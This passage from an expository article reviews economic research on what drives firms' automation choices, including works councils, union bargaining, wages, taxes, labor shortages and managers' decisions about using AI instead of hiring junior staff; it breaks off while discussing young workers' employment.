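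Adoption varies a great deal among similar firms. Acemoglu and colleagues found that among the top 1% of firms by sales in each French industry, only 13% bought robots between 2010 and 2015. Some of the others may already have had robots, and some may have had no use for them. Adoption rates were about 50% higher in industries where robots had spread quickly in other European countries, so the technology explains part of the variation. But many large firms probably could have afforded robots and did not buy them.

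Few of these studies observe anyone making a decision. The closest they come is to repeat their estimates without firms that had new managers. Bessen and colleagues dropped firms where someone new had joined the top tenth of earners in the three years before automation. The estimated losses became somewhat smaller, which they take as a sign that new managers sometimes bring in automation along with other changes. Tiedtke made a similar check in Portugal, and the results hardly changed. Both checks are crude, since a new manager may continue the old policy and an existing manager may change it.

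Average effects can also hide the choices that matter most to workers. In the fifth year of the Dutch study, about 4 more people in every 100 left automating firms than left the others. The average would be the same whether every automating firm lost 4 more workers per 100, or one firm in ten dismissed 40 per 100 while the other nine relied on normal turnover. Managers would have had much more influence over who lost a job in the second case.

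## Do unions and works councils change who is displaced?

Unions and works councils seem to have more influence over who is harmed by automation than over how much automation takes place. In German factories that installed their first robots, production workers were more likely to keep their jobs if the factory had a works council, but factories with councils also hired fewer new people. Councils did not keep robots out, and across countries, stronger rights for workers are associated with slightly more robots in some industries.

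In economic theory, giving workers a say in a firm's decisions can either slow automation or encourage it. Workers may block or delay a machine, or make the firm soften its effects. But they may also use their power to raise wages, and firms tend to automate the jobs of people who earn more than they could elsewhere.

### How bargaining power can bring in robots

*Institutions, Holdup and Automation* (Presidente, 2022) models the second prediction. In the model, a firm builds its factory and buys machinery before it hires workers and negotiates their pay, so by the time they negotiate, it has already spent money that it may not be able to recover. For example, a press that stamps car bodies is worth little outside the car industry, so if the workers refuse to run it, the firm loses most of what it paid. Economists call such spending a sunk cost, and they call it "holdup" when workers use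 the threat of that loss to demand higher pay.

Let R be the value of what a worker produces with the machinery, K the cost of the machinery, σ the share of that cost that the firm cannot recover, and β the workers' share of whatever is at stake in the negotiation. Then

wage = β × [R − K(1 − σ)]

If the firm could recover all the money it spent, it would still have K if talks failed, so the two sides divide only R − K. If it could recover none of it, they divide all of R, including the part needed to cover what the firm has already spent.

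Suppose that each worker needs machinery costing $100,000 a year and uses it to make goods worth $180,000. The firm keeps what is left after paying for both the machinery and the worker:

| Machinery cost the firm cannot recover | Wage if workers get 30% | Firm keeps | Wage if workers get 60% | Firm keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $24,000 | $56,000 | $48,000 | $32,000 |
| Half | $39,000 | $41,000 | $78,000 | $2,000 |
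| All | $54,000 | $26,000 | $108,000 | −$28,000 |

Doubling the workers' share raises the wage by $24,000 when the firm can recover everything and by $54,000 when it can recover nothing. In the bottom right corner, a firm that anticipated the negotiation would build the factory only if robots could do the work. The firm does not have to bargain with robots, and Presidente argues that firms can usually reprogram or resell them, so less of their cost is sunk.

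The model therefore predicts that when workers have more bargaining power, firms buy more robots and fewer machines that need a human operator. Both effects should be largest in industries with high sunk costs.

Presidente tests this with data on new robots in 18 industries in about 35 mostly rich countries between 1993 and 2015. To judge how much of an industry's investment is sunk, the study uses the share of second-hand equipment in American firms' purchases in 1994, because firms buy less used equipment where it is hard to resell. In industries with unusually high sunk costs, stronger constitutional labor rights, stronger employee representation and wider coverage by union agreements were each associated with 0.2 to 0.4 more new robots a year per 1,000 workers, although two of the three estimates are statistically significant only by a lenient standard. Union membership had no clear relationship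 with new robots.

Presidente acknowledges that these patterns may have other causes, since industry-level data cannot show why any one firm bought a robot. Japan also fits the pattern poorly. In 2013 the French and Japanese car industries each had roughly 100 robots per 1,000 employees, but union agreements covered almost all workers in France and well under 20% in Japan. Bargaining power may increase demand for robots, but countries can have many robots without it.

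### Do worker representatives keep machines out?

Workplaces where workers have representatives are also slightly more likely to use robots, but the explanation seems to be different. *Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice* (Belloc, Burdin and Landini, 2023) used a 2019 survey of more than 20,000 workplaces in the European Union. Within the same country and industry, workplaces with a union, works council or similar body were 7 percentage points more likely to use robots. Adjusting for differences such as workplace size and age reduced the gap to 1.4 points. For digital tools that analyze data, the gap shrank from 15 points to 3.8.

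Belloc and colleagues find a link between worker representation and robot use only where employers and unions mostly set wages above the level of the workplace, which leaves local representatives with little influence over pay. If employers were buying robots to escape expensive workers, the link should instead be strongest where representatives can push up pay. It is also no stronger at workplaces that have recently had strikes.

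Robots and digital tools were most common where employee representatives had real influence over training, working time and the organization of work. Belloc and colleagues suggest that representatives make new technology easier to introduce. Managers often need workers' knowledge of a production process before they can automate it, and workers may withhold that knowledge if they expect the firm to use it to cut their jobs. Causation could also run the other way, since a firm that has just installed robots has more training and reorganization to discuss with its staff.

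Italian law gives workers the right to set up a representative body in firms with more than 15 employees, so Belloc and colleagues could better test cause and effect by comparing firms just above and just below that size. The larger firms were no more or less likely to buy robots, but 6 percentage points more likely to buy advanced digital tools. Hiring and departures did not differ. The results vary somewhat with the method, and findings from firms this small may not apply to large factories.

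The German evidence on digital technology is mixed. Genz, Bellmann and Matthes (2018), in *Do German Works Councils Counter or Foster the Implementation of Digital Technologies?*, found in a 2016 survey that workplaces with a council generally had less digital technology. But where many staff did physically demanding work, councils were associated with more of it. Councils may welcome machines that spare workers heavy lifting and be warier of software that threatens workers' jobs or collects data about them. Stettes, in *Areas of Conflict and the Role of Works Councils*, reports that German companies with and without worker representation did not differ significantly in their number of digital technologies in 2022.

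None of these studies supports the view that representation generally keeps machines out, or that it is a major reason for buying them.

### German factories with and without a works council

Works councils appear to matter more after employers have introduced robots. German law lets employees elect a council at any workplace with at least five permanent staff, but the employees have to start the process themselves, and at most small workplaces they never do. In 2015, 41% of German workers had a council. The share ranged from 9% in workplaces with up to 50 employees to 89% in those with more than 500.

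A works council can veto a dismissal, and only a labor court can overrule the veto. The council also has a say in matters such as working hours and the monitoring of staff. It has no right to negotiate wages, but it can influence an employee's pay grade.

*Organized Labor Versus Robots?* (Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker, 2025) matched production workers at plants that installed their first robots between 2015 and 2018 with similar workers at plants that had never used robots. Matched workers were in the same industry and broad occupation, and had similar pay and experience. Either both had a works council or neither did. The sample included about 17,700 people at 718 plants, all of whom had been in their jobs for at least two years before the robots came.

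The economists measured how robots changed workers' chances of staying at plants with a council and at plants without one, then compared the two changes. Workers may leave plants with councils less often whether or not there are robots. If so, simply comparing how many workers stayed at each type of plant would mistake that difference for protection from robots.

Three years after the robots arrived, about 12% of the workers had left their plant. Where there was a works council, workers at plants with robots were about 4 percentage points more likely to have stayed than similar workers at plants without robots. There was no such increase at plants without a council.

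Some of those who left soon found other jobs, so the effect on employment was smaller. In plants without a works council, robots reduced a worker's chance of having any job after three years by only about 1 percentage point, and they had no effect in plants with a council.

For workers aged 55 to 60, robots lowered the chance of having a job by around 3 percentage points at plants without a works council, and having a council raised that chance by about 2 points. Councils did not favor older workers over younger colleagues in deciding who stayed, but older workers who left were less likely to find new jobs, so staying was worth more to them.

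Councils also protected some workers' pay. The average production worker's wage was no different at plants with a council, but people in routine manual jobs who stayed at their plant earned about 3.5% more if it had one. Wages in these jobs fell at plants without a council and held steady at plants with one. Schlenker explains in *Technologisation*, a press release from ZEW, his research institute, that robots can push people into lower-skilled and lower-paid jobs. Councils probably protected wages in part by resisting moves to lower pay grades.

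The effect of works councils on retention was clear only in the quarter of plants where workers were easiest to replace, as measured by job seekers per vacancy in the occupations the plants needed. Where replacements were scarce, firms were about as likely to keep their workers without a council as with one. This is what we would expect if councils matter mainly when managers would otherwise let people go.

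### Who paid for the protection?

Total employment changed by about the same amount at plants with and without works councils. The plants with councils kept more of their existing workers and hired significantly fewer new ones around the time they adopted robots. Some of the harm therefore fell on people those plants would otherwise have hired. In a shorter article on the same research, Findeisen and colleagues add that councils limited the earnings gains of staff outside production, which kept inequality from rising.

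Plants with councils prepared their existing workers for the change. In the years before adoption, the share of staff trained was about 5 percentage points higher at plants with a council than at plants without one. The gap widened to almost 15 points around the time of adoption and then fell to 7. Workers may also have been more willing to learn skills useful only at that plant if they expected to stay.

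Comparing plants with and without works councils comes close to holding the technology fixed and changing the institution. The plants were in the same country, in similar industries, and bought their first robots within a few years of each other. Councils affected which workers kept their jobs and whose pay fell, but had no detectable effect on whether a plant adopted robots, how many it bought per worker, or how its total employment changed.

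However, the share of robots that worked behind a safety fence was 17 percentage points higher at plants with a council than at plants without one. Fenced robots tend to be larger and more productive than the cheaper robots that work alongside people, so some of the difference in what happened to workers may be due to the type of robot rather than the council.

Productivity also rose faster at plants with a council. Before adopting robots, they produced about 12% more value per worker than similar plants without one, and afterward about 30% more. Findeisen and colleagues suggest that councils discourage so-so automation. For example, if a robot would save a firm €5 per unit but keeping and retraining the displaced workers would cost €6, the firm would wait for a better robot.

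Findeisen and colleagues do not find that firms with councils are less likely to adopt robots. This weakens that explanation, because if councils made firms turn down mediocre robots, we would expect fewer firms with councils to adopt any. Councils might offset this effect by easing the introduction of good robots, or plants with councils might be better run. The estimate of the 12% gap before adoption is also too imprecise to distinguish from zero, so it is uncertain how much the gap grew.

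The main limitation is that works councils are not randomly assigned to plants. Large, productive, well-paying plants are more likely to have one, and these plants might keep their workers through a change of technology even without a council. Comparing each worker with someone at a plant of the same council status does not solve this, because plants with councils could respond differently to robots for reasons other than the council.

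Findeisen and colleagues tested some of these reasons. The results were very similar when they allowed turnover at larger plants to follow its own trend. When they accounted for investment in buildings or computers at the time of adoption, the estimated effect on retention appeared later and was less precise, but it ended up larger. They could not test others, such as whether managers who get on well with their staff are both more likely to have a council and less likely to dismiss people.

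The margins of error may also be too narrow, because the calculations treat each matched pair of workers as independent evidence even though hundreds of people can share the same plant, robots and council. One generous employer could therefore account for many of the workers who stayed.

Still, technology alone can't easily explain whether existing workers gained or lost when similar plants automated production with robots.

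### Machines as a bargaining threat

A firm may be able to lower wages by threatening to automate, without buying a machine. In the earlier example of a $30 worker and a $25 machine, the firm would prefer to keep the worker at $24. If its threat to buy the machine is credible, it may get that lower wage, and the worker keeps the job. A study that counted robots or dismissals would miss the pay cut.

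Byambasuren (2025), in *Automation Threat and Labor Market Power*, looks for this effect in German manufacturing between 1997 and 2018. The study measures employers' power by comparing wages with the extra revenue one more worker would bring in. The lower wages are relative to that revenue, the more power the employer has. The average routine worker received 77 cents for every euro of that revenue.

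Byambasuren measured the threat by estimating how many car-industry robots each German district was likely to have, given its mix of industries. The study excludes local causes, such as a surge in orders, by using only the part of the increase that could be predicted from robot purchases in six other European countries.

Across Germany, robots had no clear effect on employers' power, but they did increase it over routine workers in eastern districts where union agreements covered relatively few people. One more robot per 1,000 workers increased employers' power there enough to lower a typical routine worker's share from about 77 cents to 75. In districts with higher union coverage, the estimated effect was about a tenth as large and could have been zero.

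Workers in eastern Germany have fewer employers to choose from, so a threat to replace them may be more effective. But the study divides workers into 12 groups by region, union coverage and type of work, and one strong result among 12 could be partly luck. The estimate for routine workers in western districts with low coverage is similar in size, which makes luck less likely, but it is too imprecise to settle the question. Wages also did not clearly fall in the districts where employers seem to have gained power.

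If the threat of automation is real, unions matter even at firms that have not automated. The threat would also complicate Presidente's argument. A union that raises wages gives a firm a reason to buy robots, but a firm without a union may be able to hold wages down just because it could buy them.

### Bargains over the machines themselves

Unions sometimes negotiate directly over technology. In 1960, the union for dockworkers on the American West Coast signed the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement with their employers. The union gave up rules that limited the size of loads and required employers to use more workers than a job needed. In return, the employers paid about $5 million a year into a fund for early retirement and guaranteed earnings, and promised not to lay off fully registered dockworkers, though this promise did not cover casual workers.

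Cargo grew so quickly in the 1960s that the fund never had to pay out the earnings guarantee. Shipping containers then eliminated most manual cargo handling, and the workforce shrank over the following decades, largely through retirement and limits on new entrants. Despite the agreement, the union began a strike in 1971 that lasted 134 days in total, partly over who would handle containers. In 2008 it accepted automated terminals, and several have since opened at the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach.

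The union on the East and Gulf Coasts has resisted automation more strongly. Its members went on strike for three days in October 2024 and won a raise of about 62% over six years. The full contract, which they ratified in February 2025, bans fully automated terminals but lets employers introduce some semi-automated equipment if they meet staffing guarantees. The union had wanted to keep out semi-automated equipment as well.

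By Presidente's reasoning, the large raise gives employers a stronger motive to automate. Until it expires in September 2030, the contract limits how far they can act on that motive. It is too early to tell how many jobs the staffing guarantees will save.

Hollywood screenwriters limited how much studios could save by using AI. They went on strike for 148 days in 2023, after the studios offered little more than annual meetings about technology. Under the resulting contract, which ran until May 2026, text written by AI did not count as source material, so a studio could not have AI write a first draft and then pay a screenwriter the lower rate for a rewrite. Studios also could not require writers to use AI, and had to tell writers if any material they gave them was generated by AI.

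The writers' contract still let studios use AI, and it left open whether they could train it on writers' scripts. It also did not oblige studios to commission anything, so its protection against AI could not help writers whose shows were no longer being made. By the union's count, television writing jobs fell by 42% in the 2023–24 season, though the strike itself and cuts in the number of new shows are much more likely causes than AI.

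German works councils have begun to negotiate over AI. *The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace* (Krzywdzinski and Wotschack, 2026) surveyed 385 companies with councils in 2024 and 440 in 2025. The number with a specialized agreement on AI rose from 4 to 31. Among the companies that reported productivity gains from AI, 82% used some of the time saved to improve products and eliminate errors, 70% reduced overtime, and 40% cut staff. The survey has no comparison group of companies without councils, so it cannot show whether councils saved jobs.

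## Do wages, taxes and labor shortages change what firms automate?

Firms tend to automate more when the workers a machine could replace become more expensive or harder to hire, even if the technology stays the same. The effect of taxes is less clear. American factories that got a tax break on equipment bought more of it, but they also hired more people. Much of this evidence comes from events that changed the payoff from automation for only some firms, such as a rise in one state's minimum wage or the sudden loss of almost half a million farm workers.

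### Minimum wages

If firms automate whenever a machine is cheaper than a worker, a higher minimum wage should lead some of them to automate. *People versus machines* (Lordan and Neumark, 2018) looked for this effect in US survey data from 1980 to 2015. States raised their minimum wages at different times and by different amounts, so the economists could compare how jobs changed in each state. They studied people with no more than a high school education, and counted a job as automatable if it was in the top third for routine tasks.

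A 10% increase in the minimum wage lowered the automatable share of low-skilled jobs by 0.31 percentage points. About 300 of every 1,000 low-skilled workers had automatable jobs, so the increase would have removed about three of those jobs. The share fell by 0.73 points in manufacturing and by 1.3 points among manufacturing workers aged 40 and over, although both estimates are imprecise. Most research on the minimum wage focuses on teenagers and would miss these effects on older workers.

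Some of these workers may have moved to other jobs, so Lordan and Neumark also checked who was still employed a year later. Among manufacturing workers aged 40 and over, a 10% increase in the minimum wage lowered the chance of still being employed by about a quarter of a percentage point more for those in automatable jobs than for the rest. Across all low-skilled workers, the difference was close to zero.

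The study has no data on machines, so its results would look the same if employers had moved routine work abroad because wages had risen. Most of the estimates for job shares also lose statistical significance when each state is allowed its own long-term trend, though they stay similar in size. Lordan and Neumark reply that a straight-line trend describes any state poorly over 35 years.

### Wages and the invention of machines

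Wages also seem to affect which machines companies invent. Suppose two German companies make packaging machinery, and one sells mainly to Italy and the other mainly to the United States. If low-skilled workers' wages rise faster in Italy, the first company has more reason to invent labor-saving machines.

Hémous, Olsen and colleagues (2024), in *Induced Automation Innovation*, made this kind of comparison for 3,236 companies, which together filed about half of the world's automation patents in machinery between 1997 and 2011. They estimated where each company's customers were from the countries where it had sought patents before 1995, and combined these estimates with wages in 41 countries. In their stricter tests, they compared companies from the same home country, so that events at home could not explain the results.

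When wages for their customers' low-skilled workers rose by 1%, companies filed 2% to 5% more automation patents two years later. Higher wages for college graduates reduced automation patents by a similar proportion, which makes sense if automated machinery needs skilled people to work with it. The same companies' patents for other machinery did not change with low-skilled wages. If strong demand had caused the increase in automation patents, we would expect those other patents to rise too.

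The wage measure is indirect because it relies on national averages and old patents rather than the wages customers paid. The wage data for the 3,236 companies are also based on the histories of only 41 countries, so chance could play a larger role than one would expect from the number of companies. To check, Hémous and colleagues randomly shuffled the countries' wage histories thousands of times. Eight of their nine main estimates for low-skilled wages remained at least weakly significant.

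They also studied the Hartz reforms of 2003 to 2005, which reduced labor costs in Germany, especially for low-skilled workers. Foreign companies more exposed to Germany then filed fewer automation patents relative to less exposed ones. By 2010, automation patenting at a company with a tenth of its market exposure in Germany had fallen by roughly a quarter relative to a company with no German exposure.

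That drop is too large for wages alone to explain. Low-skilled wages in Germany fell by about 12% relative to high-skilled wages, compared with the rest of the world. For a company with a tenth of its exposure in Germany, this amounts to a relative wage change of about 1%, which should reduce its automation patents by around 3%. The paper calls the two results consistent, but its comparison applies the full 12% to such a company. The Great Recession, which began in the middle of this period, may account for some of the difference. The direction of the effect is therefore more credible than its size.

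New inventions build on earlier ones, so the effect of a wage change can grow over time. In a simulation by Hémous and colleagues, the ratio of high-skilled to low-skilled wages is 10% lower everywhere from 1995 to 2009. The direct effect raises automation's share of machinery patents by 2 percentage points. Once inventors can build on the additional patents, the increase is 4.3 points, about as much as the share actually rose in those years. Today's technical capability therefore depends partly on past labor costs and is not entirely separate from prices and rules.

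### Losing half a million farm workers

Under the Bracero program, Mexican men came to the United States for seasonal farm work. The US government ended the program at the end of 1964, hoping that farmers would hire more Americans at higher pay. Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2018), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, studied the exclusion of almost half a million of these workers by comparing states that had relied heavily on braceros with states that had used few or none.

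"Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy" finds that excluding braceros, who were Mexican guest workers, had no clear effect on the labor market for American farm workers, and explains this by changes in technology and crops. Tomatoes are the best-known example. A mechanical harvester was already on sale, but California's growers made little use of it while they could hire braceros. Within a few years of the exclusion, machines were picking nearly all of the state's tomatoes for canning. Farmers grew less of some other crops, such as asparagus, for which no good machine existed.

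The harvester was still new in 1964, and some growers would have bought it even if the braceros had stayed. Engineers and plant breeders had also been working on machines and tougher tomatoes for years, partly because growers expected to lose the braceros. The speed of the change and the contrast with other crops suggest that the exclusion led growers to adopt the harvester sooner, but they don't show how many years sooner. The finding on wages also has a margin of error, so some American workers may have gained a little.

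Conversely, firms seem to automate less when workers arrive. Hémous and colleagues cite a study by Ethan Lewis, which found that American factories adopted less automation where immigration had increased the supply of low-skilled workers. They also cite research on a German policy that assigned immigrants to particular places, which found that the larger labor supply there discouraged automation patents.

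### Aging workforces

A shortage of workers can also develop slowly, as a population ages. In *Demographics and Automation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021) argue that industrial robots mostly do physical work that people become less able to do as they get older. They therefore expect a country with fewer workers aged 21 to 55 for each older worker to use more robots.

In 2014 the United States had 8.4 robots per 1,000 industrial workers. Japan had 13.8, Germany 17.1 and South Korea 19.7, and all three were aging faster. Across countries, a 10-percentage-point larger rise in the ratio of older to younger workers was associated with 1.6 more robots added per 1,000 workers between 1993 and 2014. The average increase over that period was 3 robots per 1,000 workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that aging explains about 35% of the variation between countries in robot adoption. If the United States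 had aged like Germany, the gap in robot adoption between the two countries would have been half as large.

Robots might affect a country's age structure, for example by discouraging young immigrants. To rule this out, Acemoglu and Restrepo predicted aging from birthrates recorded decades earlier and got very similar results. Robot adoption was related to current and future aging but not to past aging, as we would expect if firms were planning ahead. The relationship was stronger in industries that relied more on younger and middle-aged workers. Aging had no such relationship with computers or hand-operated machine tools.

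Countries that had low birthrates decades ago may still differ from others in ways that encourage robot use, such as having large car and electronics industries. The comparison between industries makes it less likely that such differences explain the whole link between aging and robot use, but the number of countries to compare is limited. Aging does help explain why Japan has many robots even though union agreements cover few of its workers.

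### Taxes on workers and machines

Taxes can change whether a worker or a machine is cheaper for a firm. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) estimate that the United States taxed labor at an effective rate of 25.5% to 33.5% in the 2010s. The rate on equipment and software was about 10% and fell to about 5% after the 2017 tax reform. The gap widened mainly because Congress let firms deduct the cost of equipment from their taxable profits sooner.

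Suppose a worker takes home $21 for a task that a machine could do for $24. Without taxes, the firm would keep the worker. If taxes take 25% of what the firm pays for labor and 5% of what it pays for the machine, the worker costs $28 and the machine costs about $25.30, so the firm automates.

Acemoglu and colleagues use a model to calculate that the best mix of taxes would raise employment by about 4%. The figure is not based on how firms responded to an actual tax change, and it depends on how easily machines replace people and on who ultimately pays the taxes. If a lower payroll tax mostly raised take-home pay, labor would not become much cheaper for employers.

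Curtis, Garrett and colleagues (2021), in *Capital Investment and Labor Demand*, studied actual factories. From 2001, a policy called bonus depreciation let American firms deduct part of the cost of new equipment immediately instead of over several years. Firms that would otherwise have waited longest for the deduction benefited most. Suppose a $100,000 machine saves a firm $35,000 in tax. At an interest rate of 7%, getting the whole saving at once is worth about $10,400 if it would normally be spread over ten years, and about $4,400 if it would be spread over three.

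The economists compared factories in industries with long normal waits to factories in industries with short ones. After the policy began, the first group invested more, and its employment rose by a little under 10% relative to the second. Average pay and productivity did not rise. Curtis and colleagues conclude that cheaper equipment lowered the factories' costs, so they produced more and needed more production workers.

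The study is good evidence that a general subsidy for equipment did not reduce employment at the factories that gained most from it, which seems to contradict the view that cheap capital eliminates jobs. But the tax break, like the French studies of industrial machinery, covered much more than automation, so the study does not show what a subsidy for robots alone would do. Some of the additional jobs may also have moved from competitors that benefited less from the policy.

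### Automating in a recession

Economic conditions can also affect when firms reorganize. A factory or office loses output while it installs new systems and retrains people, and that output is worth less when demand is low. High unemployment makes it easier to find people who can use the new technology.

Hershbein and Kahn (2018), in *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?*, compared online job advertisements from 2007 with those from 2010 to 2015. The share of advertisements with education or experience requirements rose by about 5 percentage points more in metropolitan areas hit hard by the Great Recession than in those hit less hard. Requirements rose most for routine office jobs, and firms that raised them also tended to invest more.

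Most of the increase in requirements remained at the end of 2015, after unemployment had fallen, which we would not expect if employers had asked for degrees just to narrow a large pool of applicants. The larger problem is that job advertisements describe whom employers want to hire but don't show what happened to the workers who used to do the job. The study therefore suggests that the recession sped up a change in routine work, but it doesn't measure how many workers were displaced.

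Recessions can also delay automation if firms run short of money, as may have happened at AT&T in the 1930s.

### Owners with shares in competing employers

A firm's decision may also depend on what else its shareholders own. In *From Shares to Machines*, Emmens, Hutschenreiter and colleagues (2026) test whether common ownership affects firms' choice between inventing technology that replaces workers and technology that makes them more productive. Common ownership means that the same investment companies hold shares in several firms.

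Their theory starts with an employer large enough to affect local wages. Suppose a firm has 100 workers at $30 an hour, and hiring one more would raise the local wage by one cent. The new worker would cost the firm $30 an hour plus another $1 for the existing staff. A rival firm in the same town would also have to pay the extra cent to its 300 workers, which would cost it $3 an hour. The first firm would normally ignore the rival's cost. But if the two firms share owners and the first gives the rival's profits half as much weight as its own, it will act as if the new worker costs $32.50 an hour. It would then choose a machine that costs $32 an hour, although it would have hired the worker if it had considered only its own profits.

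To test this, Emmens and colleagues used 53 mergers between investment companies from 1990 to 2010. If one investment company owned part of a firm and the other owned part of a local rival, the merger gave the two firms a common owner. These mergers probably had little to do with either firm's plans to automate. The sample included 1,923 American firms with patents.

After a merger linked a firm to others that hired in the same area, its chance of filing an automation patent in a given year rose by 22.7 percentage points, from an average of 43%. Its employment also grew more slowly. As the theory predicts, there was no significant change when the merger linked firms that hired in different areas.

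The effect is surprisingly large for such a small change in ownership. Typically, an investor with 5% of a firm merged with one that held 5% of about eight others. Mergers linking firms in different areas were far rarer, so an effect there would have been harder to detect. The patents are also a rough measure of automation. A computer program sorted them by their wording, disagreed with human readers about a fifth of the time, and counted a hair dye applicator as automation. Many of the inventions may have been products for sale rather than machines for the firm's own use, though Emmens and colleagues report similar results for patents on production methods.

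If the result holds up, some investors influence whether workers are replaced without ever having considered the question. It would also mean that two firms with the same technology and wages can have different reasons to automate, even if managers at both are doing exactly what their shareholders want.

### Robots where labor is cheap

Labor costs may also affect what happens to workers once robots arrive. *The Impact of Robots on Labour Market Transitions in Europe* (Bachmann, Gonschor and colleagues, 2022) combined robot data with surveys of workers in 16 European countries between 1998 and 2017 to study how often people in occupations with more robots moved between employment and unemployment.

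On average, robots made workers slightly less likely to become unemployed and unemployed people slightly more likely to find work. Both benefits were larger in countries where labor had been cheap at the start, such as Poland, Slovakia and Hungary. In the countries with the most expensive labor, which included the Nordic countries, Germany, Austria and Belgium, robots made it slightly harder for unemployed people to find a job. The differences were largest for people in routine occupations, whose work robots seem most able to do.

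A likely reason is that a firm with cheap labor saves little by replacing people, so it buys robots mainly to produce more or better goods. But Poland and Denmark differ in many other ways. Central European factories were taking over work from western Europe in these years, and might have hired people even without robots. Bachmann and colleagues adjust for trade and international supply chains, which should remove some but perhaps not all of this effect.

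They also leave out people who stopped looking for work. Early retirement became more common at Dutch firms that automated, and a worker who retired early would not count as a loss here. The estimate that robots raised employment in these countries by 1% to 2% of the working-age population between 2004 and 2018 may therefore be too high.

### How much do prices leave to managers?

California's growers bought tomato harvesters faster once they lost the braceros, even though the machine was the same, so capability alone didn't determine adoption. But the growers' personal preferences can't have mattered much for long either, because almost all of them switched within a few years, whatever they thought of the machine.

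Employers' preferences could have played a larger role in the minimum wage studies, because most employers did not automate in response to increases. A 10% increase in the minimum wage removed three of about 300 automatable jobs. The other employers may have had no suitable machine or found that people were still cheaper. Some may also have been reluctant to replace their staff.

An average response to wages can't separate these explanations. Suppose 100 firms could all use the same $25 machine, and the extra amount their managers would pay to keep a worker is spread evenly from nothing to $10. If the worker costs $27, the 20 least reluctant managers automate. If the cost rises to $29, 40 do. Economists would see automation rise predictably with wages, but 60 managers would still be keeping workers who cost $4 more than the machine.

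Now suppose that none of the managers is reluctant, but that installation adds between $0 and $10 to the cost of each task, depending on the building. The same 20 firms would automate at $27 and the same 40 at $29, even though all the managers would be following the cost rule rather than making a personal choice. To tell the two cases apart, we would need to know what each firm's managers believed the machine would cost and why they turned it down.

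## How are managers deciding about AI?

In 2026, managers are more willing to use AI instead of hiring a junior employee when the work is routine than when it calls for judgment. Most expect AI to leave their hiring unchanged over the next two years. American employers have been hiring fewer young people for white-collar jobs that AI could affect, but economists disagree about how much of the decline AI has caused. Companies have blamed AI for about 208,000 layoffs, and some of those companies have since hired people back.

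### An experiment with German managers

The best direct evidence on how managers decide comes from Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*. They added an experiment to a quarterly business survey that the research institute ZEW mails to chief executives in Germany. Managers at 1,435 firms in manufacturing, information technology, media and professional services answered between June and August 2026. Rost and Stephany preregistered their hypotheses, recording them in advance so that they could not adjust them to fit the results.

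All the managers read that their firm needed more long-term capacity for work that entry-level employees typically do. For 730 of them, chosen at random, the work consisted of standardized tasks such as maintaining data and doing simple research. For the other 705, the work, such as preparing recommendations for individual clients, required judgment, knowledge of the context and independent problem-solving. The managers then rated how likely they would be to use AI instead of hiring another entry-level employee, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely).

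Managers gave standardized tasks an average rating of 3.2, slightly above the midpoint. The rating for complex tasks was 0.54 points lower, after adjusting for differences between firms and respondents. Because each manager read a randomly assigned description, this is good evidence that the description caused the difference. Managers also considered it more important for a person to check the AI's output on complex tasks, but only by 0.15 points. The average for standardized tasks was already 4.3 out of 5, which left little room for an increase.

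About 7.6% of managers reported that they already used AI instead of hiring for standardized tasks, and 4.8% reported this for complex ones. These answers describe what firms do, so they deserve more weight than ratings of what a firm might do.

The managers' answers fit the cost rule, since complex work is harder to check and mistakes in it can be expensive. But the type of task explained less than 4% of the variation in their ratings, and managers who read the same description gave very different answers. Managers whose firms already used two more of the six listed kinds of AI rated AI about half a point higher, as large a difference as between standardized and complex tasks.

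That comparison was not randomized, and firms may use more AI because it suits their work. Managers may also have had different tools in mind when they read "AI applications". The spread of answers suggests that managers do not all reach the same decision about the same kind of task, but for these reasons it does not measure managerial discretion.

Rost and Stephany conclude that whether AI can replace junior employees depends on their tasks, not their junior status. The experiment supports only the claim about tasks. The alternative to AI was always an entry-level hire, so we don't know whether managers would have answered differently about an experienced hire.

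Before they read about the imaginary tasks, the managers said how they expected AI to affect their own hiring over the next two years:

| Expected effect of AI on hiring | Entry-level employees | Experienced employees |
|---|---|---|
| Decrease | 31% | 25% |
| No effect | 63% | 65% |
| Increase | 5.5% | 10% |

Rost and Stephany had predicted that firms would want more experienced people to direct and check the AI. The managers instead expected to hire fewer experienced people and fewer beginners, with the larger reduction for beginners. Among firms with at least 100 employees in the information economy, which here includes professional services, 43% expected to hire fewer beginners. This is a share of firms, not jobs, so a few firms that hire many more people could outweigh many that each hire slightly fewer.

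Stated intentions are weak evidence of what managers will do. The experiment did not mention wages, the price of the AI or the quality of the applicants, and a manager who preferred AI in the experiment may change their mind after meeting a good candidate. About one in eight of the firms that ZEW contacted ended up in the study, and the managers who answered knew AI unusually well. Two-thirds of them used it at least several times a week. In 2025, only 24% of German firms used generative AI and 67% had no plans to, according to IWH's *Künstliche Intelligenz und Arbeitsmarkt* (2026).

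### Cuts that executives report and expect

Surveys of how many jobs are at stake give fairly small numbers. Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues, for example, expected a 0.7% cut in jobs over three years, or seven jobs in a company of 1,000.

A survey by the consultancy Mercer sounds much more alarming, with 99% of executives expecting AI to lead to layoffs within two years, according to TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect*. But the two surveys may not conflict, because the 99% figure doesn't show how many jobs executives expect to cut. An executive who expects to lay off seven people out of 1,000 also expects layoffs.

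Even in customer service, where chatbots are common, most managers had not cut staff by late 2025. The research and advisory company Gartner surveyed 321 customer-service leaders that October and found that 20% had reduced their headcount while adopting AI, TechSpot reports. Human resources executives say they see AI's effects more in merged roles and avoided hiring, according to SIEPR.

Firms could also respond by paying beginners less. *KI drückt die Löhne* (Pappelbaum, 2026) reports that many German companies that use AI expect it to lower wages over the next five years, especially for people with little experience. Lower pay might save some beginners' jobs by making them cheaper relative to AI. In American payroll data, however, Brynjolfsson and colleagues find little difference in base pay between jobs that are more and less exposed to AI. Any adjustment there has so far been in the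 number of young people in the more exposed jobs.

### The dispute over young workers

From November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the others. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report this difference as a 19% shortfall, because if both groups started at 100, the first fell to 89, which is 19% less than the second group's 110.

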